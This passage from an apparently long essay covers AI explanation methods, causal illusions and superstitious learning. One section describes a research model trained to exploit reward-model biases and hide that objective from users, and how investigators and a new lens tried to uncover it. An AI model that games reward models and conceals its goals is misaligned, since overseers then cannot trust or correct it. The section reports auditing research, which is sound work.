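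LIME makes larger changes. The software divides a photograph into patches and greys out a random selection of them in each copy. It then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per patch, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula is therefore a local approximation and may be wrong about other photographs.

Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings. The features join the "team" one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins, and its score is the average over every possible order of joining. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the formula is

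φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of features in *S*, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a network checks lung scans for a shadow and a printed marker. It puts the probability of disease at 10% when a scan has neither, 40% with the shadow alone, 70% with the marker alone and 90% with both. If the shadow is added first, it contributes 30 points and the marker then contributes 50. If the marker is added first, it contributes 60 and the shadow 20. Shapley values average each feature's contributions over the two orders, giving 25 points for the shadow and 55 for the marker, which add up to the full rise of 80. With 20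 features there are more than a million sets to try, so practical software works from a sample. Someone must also decide what a scan "without" the shadow looks like.

These methods can disagree even when they are calculated correctly. Suppose the network instead gives 90% whenever the shadow, the marker or both are present, and 10% otherwise. On a scan with both, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes one feature at a time scores both at zero. Gradients tend to have the same problem wherever the output has levelled off. Shapley values give each feature 40 points. LIME gives each a score between 0 and 40, depending on how strongly it favours copies close to the original. Each method correctly measures something different, but a doctor who sees only a coloured scan can't tell what was measured.

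### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps hardly depend on the network they are meant to explain. A map that highlights a bird may therefore be weak evidence that the network recognises birds by their shape, however convincing it looks.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a test of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. Researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network had learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad did. In maps that multiplied the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, presumably because the multiplication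 copies part of the photograph into the map.

In the other check, the researchers trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that, for a handwritten zero, many methods produced sensible-looking maps even though the network did no better than guessing. Only two of the tested methods fully passed the checks. The textbook treats these checks as a minimum that any explanation method should meet, so even passing them proves little.

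Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any network or training. An outline is also roughly what a person would draw if asked how they recognised the bird. Researchers who see an outline on the map are therefore likely to accept it and draw a false conclusion about the network, which a comparison with random weights would have refuted.

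*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of the failures in these checks may come from the tasks used in the experiments and not from the methods. Some numerical measures also differed between maps that looked much the same, so a map may contain more information about the network than a viewer can see.

Detecting shortcuts is harder than passing these checks. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that definitely relied on artificial clues planted in the training images. They then tried three kinds of explanation: one used attribution, one checked whether a concept chosen by the user affects the network, and one ranked the training examples behind a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know what the clue was, and the results were especially poor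 for clues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution also sometimes pointed to a clue that the network did not use.

The horse photographs were an easier case because the source tag was visible and always in the same corner. A blur covers the whole background, so a map has no particular spot to highlight. The second failure could be just as serious, because developers might spend months removing a marker that had no effect on the network's answers.

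*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) presents a method for scoring how well an explanation technique can reveal a spurious clue that nobody has identified beforehand. Some techniques may be effective at this despite the failures above if their explanations contain the information but people can't see it, as happened with the blue borders in the aeroplane heatmaps.

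### Pulling the features apart

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites the list of activations in a layer, *x*, as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is a direction that should correspond to one feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the current input. Most strengths should be zero. In the standard version, training therefore minimises

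squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths

where λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose layers have 2,304 dimensions. Nobody can label that many directions by hand, so a language model reads the passages that activate a direction most strongly and writes a short description. Early dictionaries contained directions for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers have since built them for commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

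The pentagon shows how an autoencoder can identify the wrong features even with a perfect dictionary. When features 1 and 3 are both present, it can reconstruct the point exactly by using both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also reconstruct the point by using feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, for a penalty of 0.618λ. Training favours the second description because its penalty is lower, even though feature 2 is not present.

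Korznikov and colleagues measured how often autoencoders find the right features by testing them on artificial activations whose features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

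When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs found 3 out of 3,200. The method can therefore succeed, but nobody could tell from the usual score whether it had. The bias towards common features is also a problem for safety work, because a trigger phrase like the one in the insecure-code experiment occurs very rarely, so the feature that responds to it is among those an autoencoder is most likely to miss. Part of the problem may lie in the networks themselves, since the toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also tended to represent frequent features better.

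### Plausible features from random numbers

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. One common score measures how interpretable the directions are. A language model describes a direction, and a second copy of the model uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate that direction. Half of the passages do, so random guessing scores 0.5.

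Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed the directions or activation patterns at random values, or kept them close to those values. Normal autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and the partly random ones 0.87. On finding single directions that identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69. They also tested edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language its people speak. The normal versions scored 0.72 on these and the partly random ones 0.73.

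In the most successful random version, training could still turn each direction by up to 37° from its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Training clearly contributes something, because when the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that one design explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing scores of another fell from over 0.7 to around 0.6. But completely fixed directions did as well as trained ones at identifying concepts in one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone inflates this score, since some of the tens of thousands of directions will match almost any concept by chance. If one direction in 10,000 matched a given concept by luck, a dictionary of 73,728 would contain about seven matches.

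In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. The random versions had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings their features scored about as high for interpretability as those of the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control where random noise replaced the words, the scores fell to roughly the level of chance.

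The structure probably comes from the text. Language consists of items that are individually rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern. An autoencoder can then find a direction that responds to legal terms because they are distinctive, whether or not the network uses them. Researchers who conclude from this that the model has learned a concept of law are mistaking a property of the text for a property of the model.

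Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless. In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual scores don't measure this difference, but a better one could. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself, and propose requiring new designs to beat the random versions. That standard seems fair, and a readable label is weak evidence until someone has made the comparison.

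### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't show how a network gets from one to another. Attribution graphs are meant to show this by combining a dictionary of features with attribution. For a single input, the software estimates how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output, then draws the strongest contributions as arrows. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a graph might lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin".

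The graph is closer to an explanation than a list of features is, because researchers can test it. If they replace "Texas" with "California" inside the network, the answer should change to "Sacramento". But the graph describes a single input, and the network may answer another question about capitals in a different way. The graph also leaves out any feature that isn't in the dictionary.

### A search for a hidden objective

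In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether investigators could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to treat reward models, the programs that score answers during training, as having certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that objective from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

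Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective. This is encouraging because the teams were looking for an unknown problem, and explanations of image networks had failed in that situation. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

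*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, returns to a model of this kind with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the network's final layer, at the current word and every later one. They average the result over 1,000 texts to get a fixed table of numbers, which turns any set of activations in that layer into a ranked list of the words they tend to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

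In one demonstration, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. To check that the words the lens showed affected the model's output, the researchers also asked it to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

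Almost any large change to the activations might disturb an answer, so the researchers needed a comparison. They split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder, scaled both to the same size, and swapped each in turn. The readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The remainder did so in 5% of trials, although it made up about 93% of the pattern.

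On the model with the hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective. Many saliency maps lacked this kind of control. However, the researchers already knew the objective when they chose which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to pick them out of a list of 25 words that included ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

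The lens also misses a great deal, since the part of the activations it can describe accounts for at most 10% of their variation. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It can also miss information that the model is using. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared when they asked which part of speech came next. A habit that training has made automatic might likewise not appear. A clean reading is therefore not evidence that a model has no hidden objective, and the researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring.

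### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Better tools might fix many of these problems, but Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for some decisions of advanced AI, no tool can produce an explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He is mainly concerned with systems far more intelligent than people and accepts that a program for noughts and crosses is easy to explain.

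He gives the example of a network that decides whether to approve a mortgage using a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of every fact and weight would be accurate but useless. An explanation limited to the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

Whether the other 98 facts could have changed the outcome depends on the case. Suppose the bank adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. If an applicant's income and debts subtract 12 points and the other facts could add at most 5, then "your income and debts ruled out the loan" is short and completely accurate. If they subtract only 3 points, the same sentence is false. The example shows only that some short explanations fail. But for a deep network, it may be very hard to prove that no combination of the other facts would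 have changed the outcome.

Yampolskiy also offers a mathematical argument based on data compression. There are eight sequences of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty sequence, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same shortened form. The same holds at any length. If an explanation is a compressed version of a decision and the model behind it, some decisions cannot have an explanation.

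The counting is correct, but it applies to all possible sequences, most of which look random. Trained networks are not random in this sense, since they can be pruned without being ruined. The argument also holds only if an explanation must preserve everything relevant to the decision, but a patient who asks whether the marker on her scan affected the diagnosis doesn't need the whole network. Compression alone doesn't make a network understandable, since even a pruned one is too large to follow.

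Yampolskiy's third argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. He treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But a network computes its output for a given input in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the network produces that output. There might still be no proof that the decision was right. Yampolskiy tends to conflate these two kinds of proof, as when he describes an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision is correct. He also concedes that translating decisions into statements about numbers may not preserve their meaning.

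The strongest part of Yampolskiy's case doesn't depend on a theorem. Like Søgaard, he argues that human memory is limited, so the complete account of some decisions may be too long or too complicated for anyone to understand. The five-feature network is a counterexample to his stronger claim that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable", because a page of arithmetic explains exactly when and why the network makes a false reading. Large networks may never have such a complete explanation, but narrow questions about them can still have exact answers. If a hospital covers the marker on a scan and the diagnosis changes from "sick" to "healthy", its staff know for certain that covering the marker changed that result, even if they understand nothing else about the network.

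## What is superstitious learning?

Most people who use a network follow its output, watch how things turn out and form their own ideas about why it worked, without ever covering a marker to see what happens. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how such ideas go wrong, at first in pigeons, and organisation theorists later described a similar problem in companies.

### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment with eight hungry pigeons. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a food hopper swung within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another repeatedly thrust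 its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

Skinner explained the habits with a feedback loop. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it becomes a little more likely to turn again. It is then more likely to be turning at the next feeding, which strengthens the habit further. He expected short intervals to work best, partly because a bird does fewer other things between feedings. Once a habit had formed, it could survive with much less frequent feeding. One bird hopped from side to side although food came only once a minute, and after Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit had mostly faded.

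He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck. The food would have come just as often whatever the pigeons did, but they behaved as if they were causing it.

### Was it accidental reward?

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings, over dozens of daily sessions. Turning, wing flapping and similar movements mostly occurred soon after a feeding and rarely coincided with the next one, so food can hardly have rewarded them. Just before the food arrived, the birds nearly always pecked at the wall around the feeder.

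The way the pecking began is the bigger problem for Skinner. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds fed regardless of their behaviour spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than doing anything else. Food also followed this act most often, so on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having not pecked in the earlier ones.

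Pigeons peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the birds come to peck whenever food is due, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before a meal. They admit that this doesn't explain every case. One of their birds kept putting its head in the feeder until they changed the timing of the food, and other laboratories had seen different habits last for a long time.

Later work has mostly gone against Skinner. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews this work and points out that Skinner's paper contains only one quantitative record. It describes nine experiments by Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in which nearly all the birds circled away from the feeder after eating, then came back to step and bob their heads in front of it. If each bird had learned to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when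 food arrived, their habits should have differed much more. Timberlake and Lucas think the birds were going through a compressed version of a natural search for food. In other experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food often nearly stopped pecking when food began to arrive whether or not they pecked, although some of their pecks must still have come just before it.

Skinner wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that he was "quite sure" of his original observation, which he had often repeated in lectures. His critics accept that regular feeding produces odd rituals but deny that accidental reward is the cause.

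### Do people do the same?

Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, put 20 students one at a time in front of three levers and a counter without telling them to do anything specific. Points appeared on the counter every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or varying intervals, and the levers had no effect. Only three students developed persistent superstitious behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that the effect is not very common in people and that accidental reward may not be its cause.

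A useless action is more likely to persist when it accompanies a useful one. *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) describes an experiment in which pressing one button was sometimes rewarded and pressing another never was. People often kept pressing both, because a press on the useless button was often followed by a rewarded press on the other. When the researchers imposed a delay between a press on the useless button and any later reward, most or all of the useless pressing stopped.

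People can also pick up a superstition from someone else. Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, gave 38 people a computer task in which points appeared at irregular times whether or not they clicked on a coloured rectangle. Ten people worked alone for three sessions. Their average rating of their control over the points fell from 4.6 out of 10 after the first session to 2.3 after the third, and most clicked less over time. The others worked in chains, each watching one person do the task before taking over. The first person in every chain was secretly working with the researchers and clicked only while points were on offer.

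In the two chains where the colours kept their meaning, nearly everyone copied this pattern, and participants claimed more control than people who had worked alone. The groups were small, and each person did only one short session, so they had less time to find out that clicking was useless. Many workplaces are similar, because people move on and their successors take over the procedures.

### Coincidence and contingency

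Skinner was willing to call food contingent on a movement if it merely came after it. Researchers who study how people judge causes use the word for a comparison. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, give the standard formula:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

A positive ΔP means the outcome is more likely with the action than without it. If ΔP is zero, the action appears to make no difference, however often the action and the outcome occur together.

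Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions and follows the advice of an AI system in 80 of them.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Share of good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Did not follow it | 16 | 4 | 80% |

ΔP = 64/80 − 16/20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

The manager can remember 64 occasions on which she followed the advice and things went well. These successes were real, and they outnumber the 16 failures by four to one, but the advice made no difference. She can only tell this by comparing them with the 20 decisions in which she ignored the advice, which are the easiest to forget.

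Now suppose she follows the advice every time. After 100 decisions she has 80 good outcomes, 20 bad ones and an empty second row. The second probability would be 0 divided by 0, so she cannot calculate ΔP. She knows only that it equals 0.8 − *q*, where *q* is the share of her decisions that would have turned out well without the advice. ΔP could therefore be anything from 0.8, if she owes every success to the AI, to −0.2, if every decision would have turned out well without it and the advice is doing harm. With another thousand decisions of the same kind, she could estimate the 0.8 more precisely but would learn nothing about *q*. She might be able to estimate *q* from her records from before she had the AI, if little else has changed since.

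Even with both rows, the answer is uncertain. The second row has only 20 decisions, so luck could easily have produced 14 or 18 good outcomes instead of 16, and ΔP would then have been 0.1 or −0.1. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (2020) suggests that such flukes account for much of people's false sense of control. Participants often claimed to control events they had no influence over, but their claims tracked chance correlations between their actions and the outcomes.

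The two rows must also contain similar cases. Suppose that 90% of mildly ill patients and 40% of severely ill ones recover, with or without an AI's advice. A doctor follows the advice for 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and relies on her own judgment for 20 mild and 80 severe ones. Of the patients treated on the AI's advice, 72 + 8 = 80 recover, and of the others, 18 + 32 = 50. ΔP is 0.3 although the advice is useless. Assigning patients at random would make the two groups similar on average, which is why scientists prefer experiments to records.

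### When the illusion is strongest

In a typical experiment by Matute and her colleagues, participants play a doctor and see the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, one after another. Some of the patients took a drug, and some recovered. Participants then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers set ΔP to zero, so the right answer is 0, but participants often rate the drug higher.

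The ratings rise when recovery is common, and also when many patients take the drug. People rate the drug as more effective if 75% of patients recover regardless of treatment than if 25% do. They also rate it as more effective if 75% of patients take it than if 25% do, even when the recovery rate is the same. The illusion is strongest when both percentages are high, because more patients then happen to both take the drug and recover.

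Frequent use and belief can then reinforce each other. In one experiment, participants chose which patients should get a useless drug. One group learned that every patient who took it suffered side effects, while the other group saw none. The group that saw no side effects gave the drug more often, so they saw fewer untreated patients recover and ended up believing more strongly that it worked.

To test whether people fool themselves mainly about their own actions, the researchers had one group decide who got the drug while each member of a second group watched the exact sequence that one of the deciders had produced. Both groups had similar illusions, so frequency of use seems to have mattered more than personal involvement.

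*Illusions of causality* is a review by the group that ran many of these experiments. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and some participants may have chosen a middling number because they were unsure. Still, there is some evidence that the results carry over to ordinary life. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (2024) cites several studies in which people with stronger illusions in this kind of task also held more superstitious and pseudoscientific beliefs. These experiments measure what people believe, whereas Skinner and Ono measured what their subjects did. The evidence for false beliefs is much better than the evidence for accidental reward.

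### Superstition in organisations

Levitt and March (1988) brought the idea into organisation theory in *Organizational Learning*. They say superstitious learning occurs when people have a compelling sense of having learned something but "the connections between actions and outcomes are misspecified". Their examples include technicians, who easily form superstitious ideas about a new technology from their experience with it, and managers who were promoted for good results and now overestimate how well they can control risks.

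Superstitious learning occurs mainly when success hardly depends on what the organisation does. In very good times, or when targets are low, almost any routine will succeed. A company then credits the routine it happens to be using and commits to it, although the choice may have been nearly arbitrary. In very bad times nothing works, and the company keeps changing its routines in search of one that does. Whatever the conditions, if a company keeps resetting its target to match its latest results, whether it meets the target is almost a matter of chance.

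Levitt and March add that it is hard to learn from ordinary experience, for reasons that nobody in the organisation can control. There are too few cases to learn from in such a complicated world, especially when it is changing fast. Once a routine is settled, people stop trying the alternatives that could have shown whether it works. Organisations also record lessons in rules and manuals without the history behind them, so a newcomer may have no way to tell that the original evidence was a run of good luck.

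### Mergers of American banks

In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) looked for this kind of learning in corporate acquisitions. A bank that buys another bank must make many connected decisions quickly. Afterwards it is hard to judge how well the purchase went, because the buyer merges the acquired bank's accounts into its own. Zollo argues that managers in this position judge their competence by how much experience they have, so their confidence grows faster than their competence. He calls this a confidence trap.

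In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States. Of the 164 that qualified, 51 replied. The main analysis covers 167 acquisitions made between 1986 and 1995 by the 29 banks that had made enough acquisitions and given complete enough answers. Managers rated each of their bank's acquisitions from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"). For each acquisition, Zollo measured the bank's past success as the share of its earlier acquisitions rated 1 or 2. He measured the acquisition's outcome by the buyer's share returns over the next 36 months, compared with those of companies of similar size and valuation.

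The managers' ratings had almost no relation to the share returns, with a correlation of 0.063. Managers who rated their earlier acquisitions more highly tended to get lower returns on the next one.

That alone would be weak evidence. An unusually good run tends to be followed by something more ordinary, and a bank that has had trouble may try harder next time. Zollo therefore also tested whether the link grew stronger with experience, as it should if experience was feeding overconfidence. He fitted a formula in which the effect of past success on the next acquisition could vary:

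effect of past success = β₁ + β₂ × experience + β₃ × written tools + β₄ × variety

Experience is the number of earlier acquisitions. Written tools are documents and software for managing a purchase, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models. Variety is how much the acquired banks differed in profitability before the purchase. The estimate of β₂ was negative, so past success was a worse sign for banks that had made more acquisitions. The estimates of β₃ and β₄ were positive, so written tools and variety reduced the harmful effect of past success. That effect disappeared in banks with one standard deviation more written tools than average. Zollo argues that writing a manual forces managers to spell out what they think caused what, and that varied experience gives them contrasting cases to learn from.

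The result fits the theory, but Zollo never measured confidence directly. Managers rated old acquisitions from memory, and the 167 acquisitions were made by only 29 banks, so they are not independent cases. Share returns also depend on what investors expected, so a bank with a good reputation may disappoint them without managing its acquisitions any worse. Well-run banks may also write more manuals, which could explain the finding about written tools.

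### A missing explanation is not a false lesson

A false lesson is a belief that something produces an outcome when a proper comparison would show that it doesn't. People who worry about opaque networks often fail to distinguish three situations, only two of which involve a false lesson.

Suppose a careful trial shows that patients do better when doctors follow a network's advice, but nobody knows why. If the doctors conclude only that the advice helps, they believe nothing false. They do take on what the law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, because they are using an answer that nobody can yet explain.

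In a different hospital, 80% of patients recover when doctors follow the network's advice, and 80% would have recovered without it. If the doctors there are convinced that the network helps, they believe in an effect that does not exist. Comparing similar patients treated with and without the advice would show that it makes no difference.

People can also be right that a network works but wrong about how it works. A hospital may use a network to decide which scans a radiologist should read first, and sick patients may well get treatment sooner. The staff think the network recognises diseased lungs, but it actually recognises the marker from the scanner used for very ill patients. A trial at that hospital would confirm that the network helps, but it would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the staff would have to compare the network's results on the same scans with the marker visible and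 covered. Otherwise they may not discover the mistake until the hospital buys new scanners.

Levitt and March's definition covers both believing in an effect that does not exist and wrongly explaining a real one, since either way people are mistaken about what leads to what. The people who pressed a useless button along with a useful one made the second mistake, because their routine did bring rewards. Skinner may have made it too, since his feeding schedule did produce rituals, but probably not for the reason he gave.

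### What opaque networks add

Applying the term "superstitious learning" to people who rely on AI extends it beyond its use in psychology and organisation theory. Studies of pigeons, invented patients and bank mergers suggest where to expect superstitious learning among these people, but they cannot show how often it happens.

A network that works well creates the conditions that Matute and colleagues found most misleading. Good outcomes are common, and when advice costs little and has no visible side effects, people can easily follow it every time, so they never see what happens when they don't.

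Opacity adds to this because it lets people supply their own explanation for a network's results. A saliency map that traces a plausible outline may only strengthen a wrong guess. Wrong guesses are likely when a network relies on a shortcut, because it performs well for a reason that hardly anyone would think of.

Organisations can also have less experience with a network than they think. Developers replace networks often, so a lesson about one version may be out of date before anyone has seen enough cases to check it. And when fifty hospitals buy the same network and report good results, their reports are not independent, because the network may be relying on the same shortcut in every hospital. Levitt and March warned that organisations that pool their experience tend to overestimate how much of it there is.

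Frequent, measurable feedback helps prevent superstitious learning, and many uses of AI have far more of it than a bank that buys a few competitors in a decade. But frequent feedback is not enough. Skinner's pigeons got a clear result every 15 seconds, but no information about what would have happened if they had stood still.

Predictions are therefore safer than advice. If a network forecasts rain, anyone can check the forecast the next day and compare it with a simpler forecast, whether or not they took an umbrella. If it recommends a treatment, the doctor sees only what happened after the treatment she chose. Matute and colleagues ran a simple computer model of learning on cases where ΔP was zero. The model's false association faded after enough cases, but some of those cases lacked the supposed cause. Staff can collect similar cases by recording a network's advice on some decisions without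 acting on it.

Even good feedback is much more likely to expose an effect that does not exist than a wrong explanation for a real one. The pneumonia network used the hospital an image came from as a clue. Daily checks against radiologists' reports would probably not have revealed this, because the clue would have kept working at the hospitals that supplied the training images.

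## Do people adopt results from AI that they cannot explain?

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the New York fashion company behind Coach and Kate Spade, employees accepted more recommendations from an algorithm they could not interpret than from one they could. The employees were allocators, who decide how many units of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report the experiment in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*.

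According to Brown in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the recommendation for half of the decisions came from a simple formula, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Recommendations from both often contradicted the allocators' first judgment.

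A simple formula is easy to second-guess. Suppose it gives the latest week's sales a weight of 50% and the two weeks before it 30% and 20%, and a store sold 10, 6 and 4 handbags in those weeks. The weighted average is 5 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 7.6, which gives a recommendation of about eight bags. An allocator can see that most of this comes from the 10, decide that a tour group must have bought those bags, and send five. In interviews, allocators often told similar stories about how the inputs had led to the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the process better than they did. When the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

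The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine learning model, which reassured them, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to opacity alone. The explanation of the allocators' motives is based on 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made such decisions. DeStefano and colleagues limit their claim to situations where people feel very uncertain.

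The false lessons found at Tapestry were about the algorithm that people could read. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022) likewise reports a field experiment in which explanations let people's prior beliefs bias their decisions. At Tapestry, following the opaque model seems to have been better for sales. But the Tapestry experiment measured what the allocators did with the model's recommendations, not what they came to believe about handbags. It also doesn't show whether they would have kept any habits they picked up from the model after losing access to it.

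### Errors that outlast the AI

Helena Matute, one of the psychologists behind the research on causal illusions, has tested this with Lucía Vicente. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half, it was positive if it had more light cells.

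The first experiment had 169 psychology students, 85 of whom saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. The recommendations were correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which were 40% dark and 60% light. Students with the AI misclassified 2.21 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it. The more of these errors students made, the more accurate they thought the AI was.

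In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and 99 others did so without it. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without the AI. The people who had used it earlier kept making its errors.

They may have learned a rule from the AI. Under the first version of the instructions, all the AI's answers fit the rule that a sample is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark. Someone who thought the AI was an expert could have concluded that the real cut-off was lower than the instructions said. They might also just have stopped looking closely at samples near the middle.

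The effect was limited, since students with the AI still got nearly eight of the ten misleading samples right. The disease was fictitious, and the students had little reason to care about their answers. But they knew the correct rule and could check every recommendation by eye. A doctor who uses a network to detect things she can't see has no such rule to check it against.

Some evidence comes from real clinics. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed which criteria the model used. If so, they had learned from a model that nobody had explained to them, and the quality of what they learned depended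 on the model and on how well they had guessed.

Vicente and Matute also tried to prevent the effect. They told some of 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The first wording made students less likely to follow the wrong recommendations or pick up the bias. In a later experiment with 243 people, a general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who had the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it.

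An AI can also exaggerate a bias it learned from people and pass it back to them. Glickman and Sharot studied this with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, when the correct rate was 50%. A network trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time.

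A network can easily exaggerate a slight tendency in human judgments. If 53% of people call an unclear group of faces sad, a network that always picks the most common answer will call it sad every time. New participants who saw the network's answers drifted towards "sad", even when they judged a group before seeing the network's answer for it. They drifted more than participants who saw other people's answers. The study found similar effects in other tasks, including one with a popular image generator.

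### Learning from Go and chess programs

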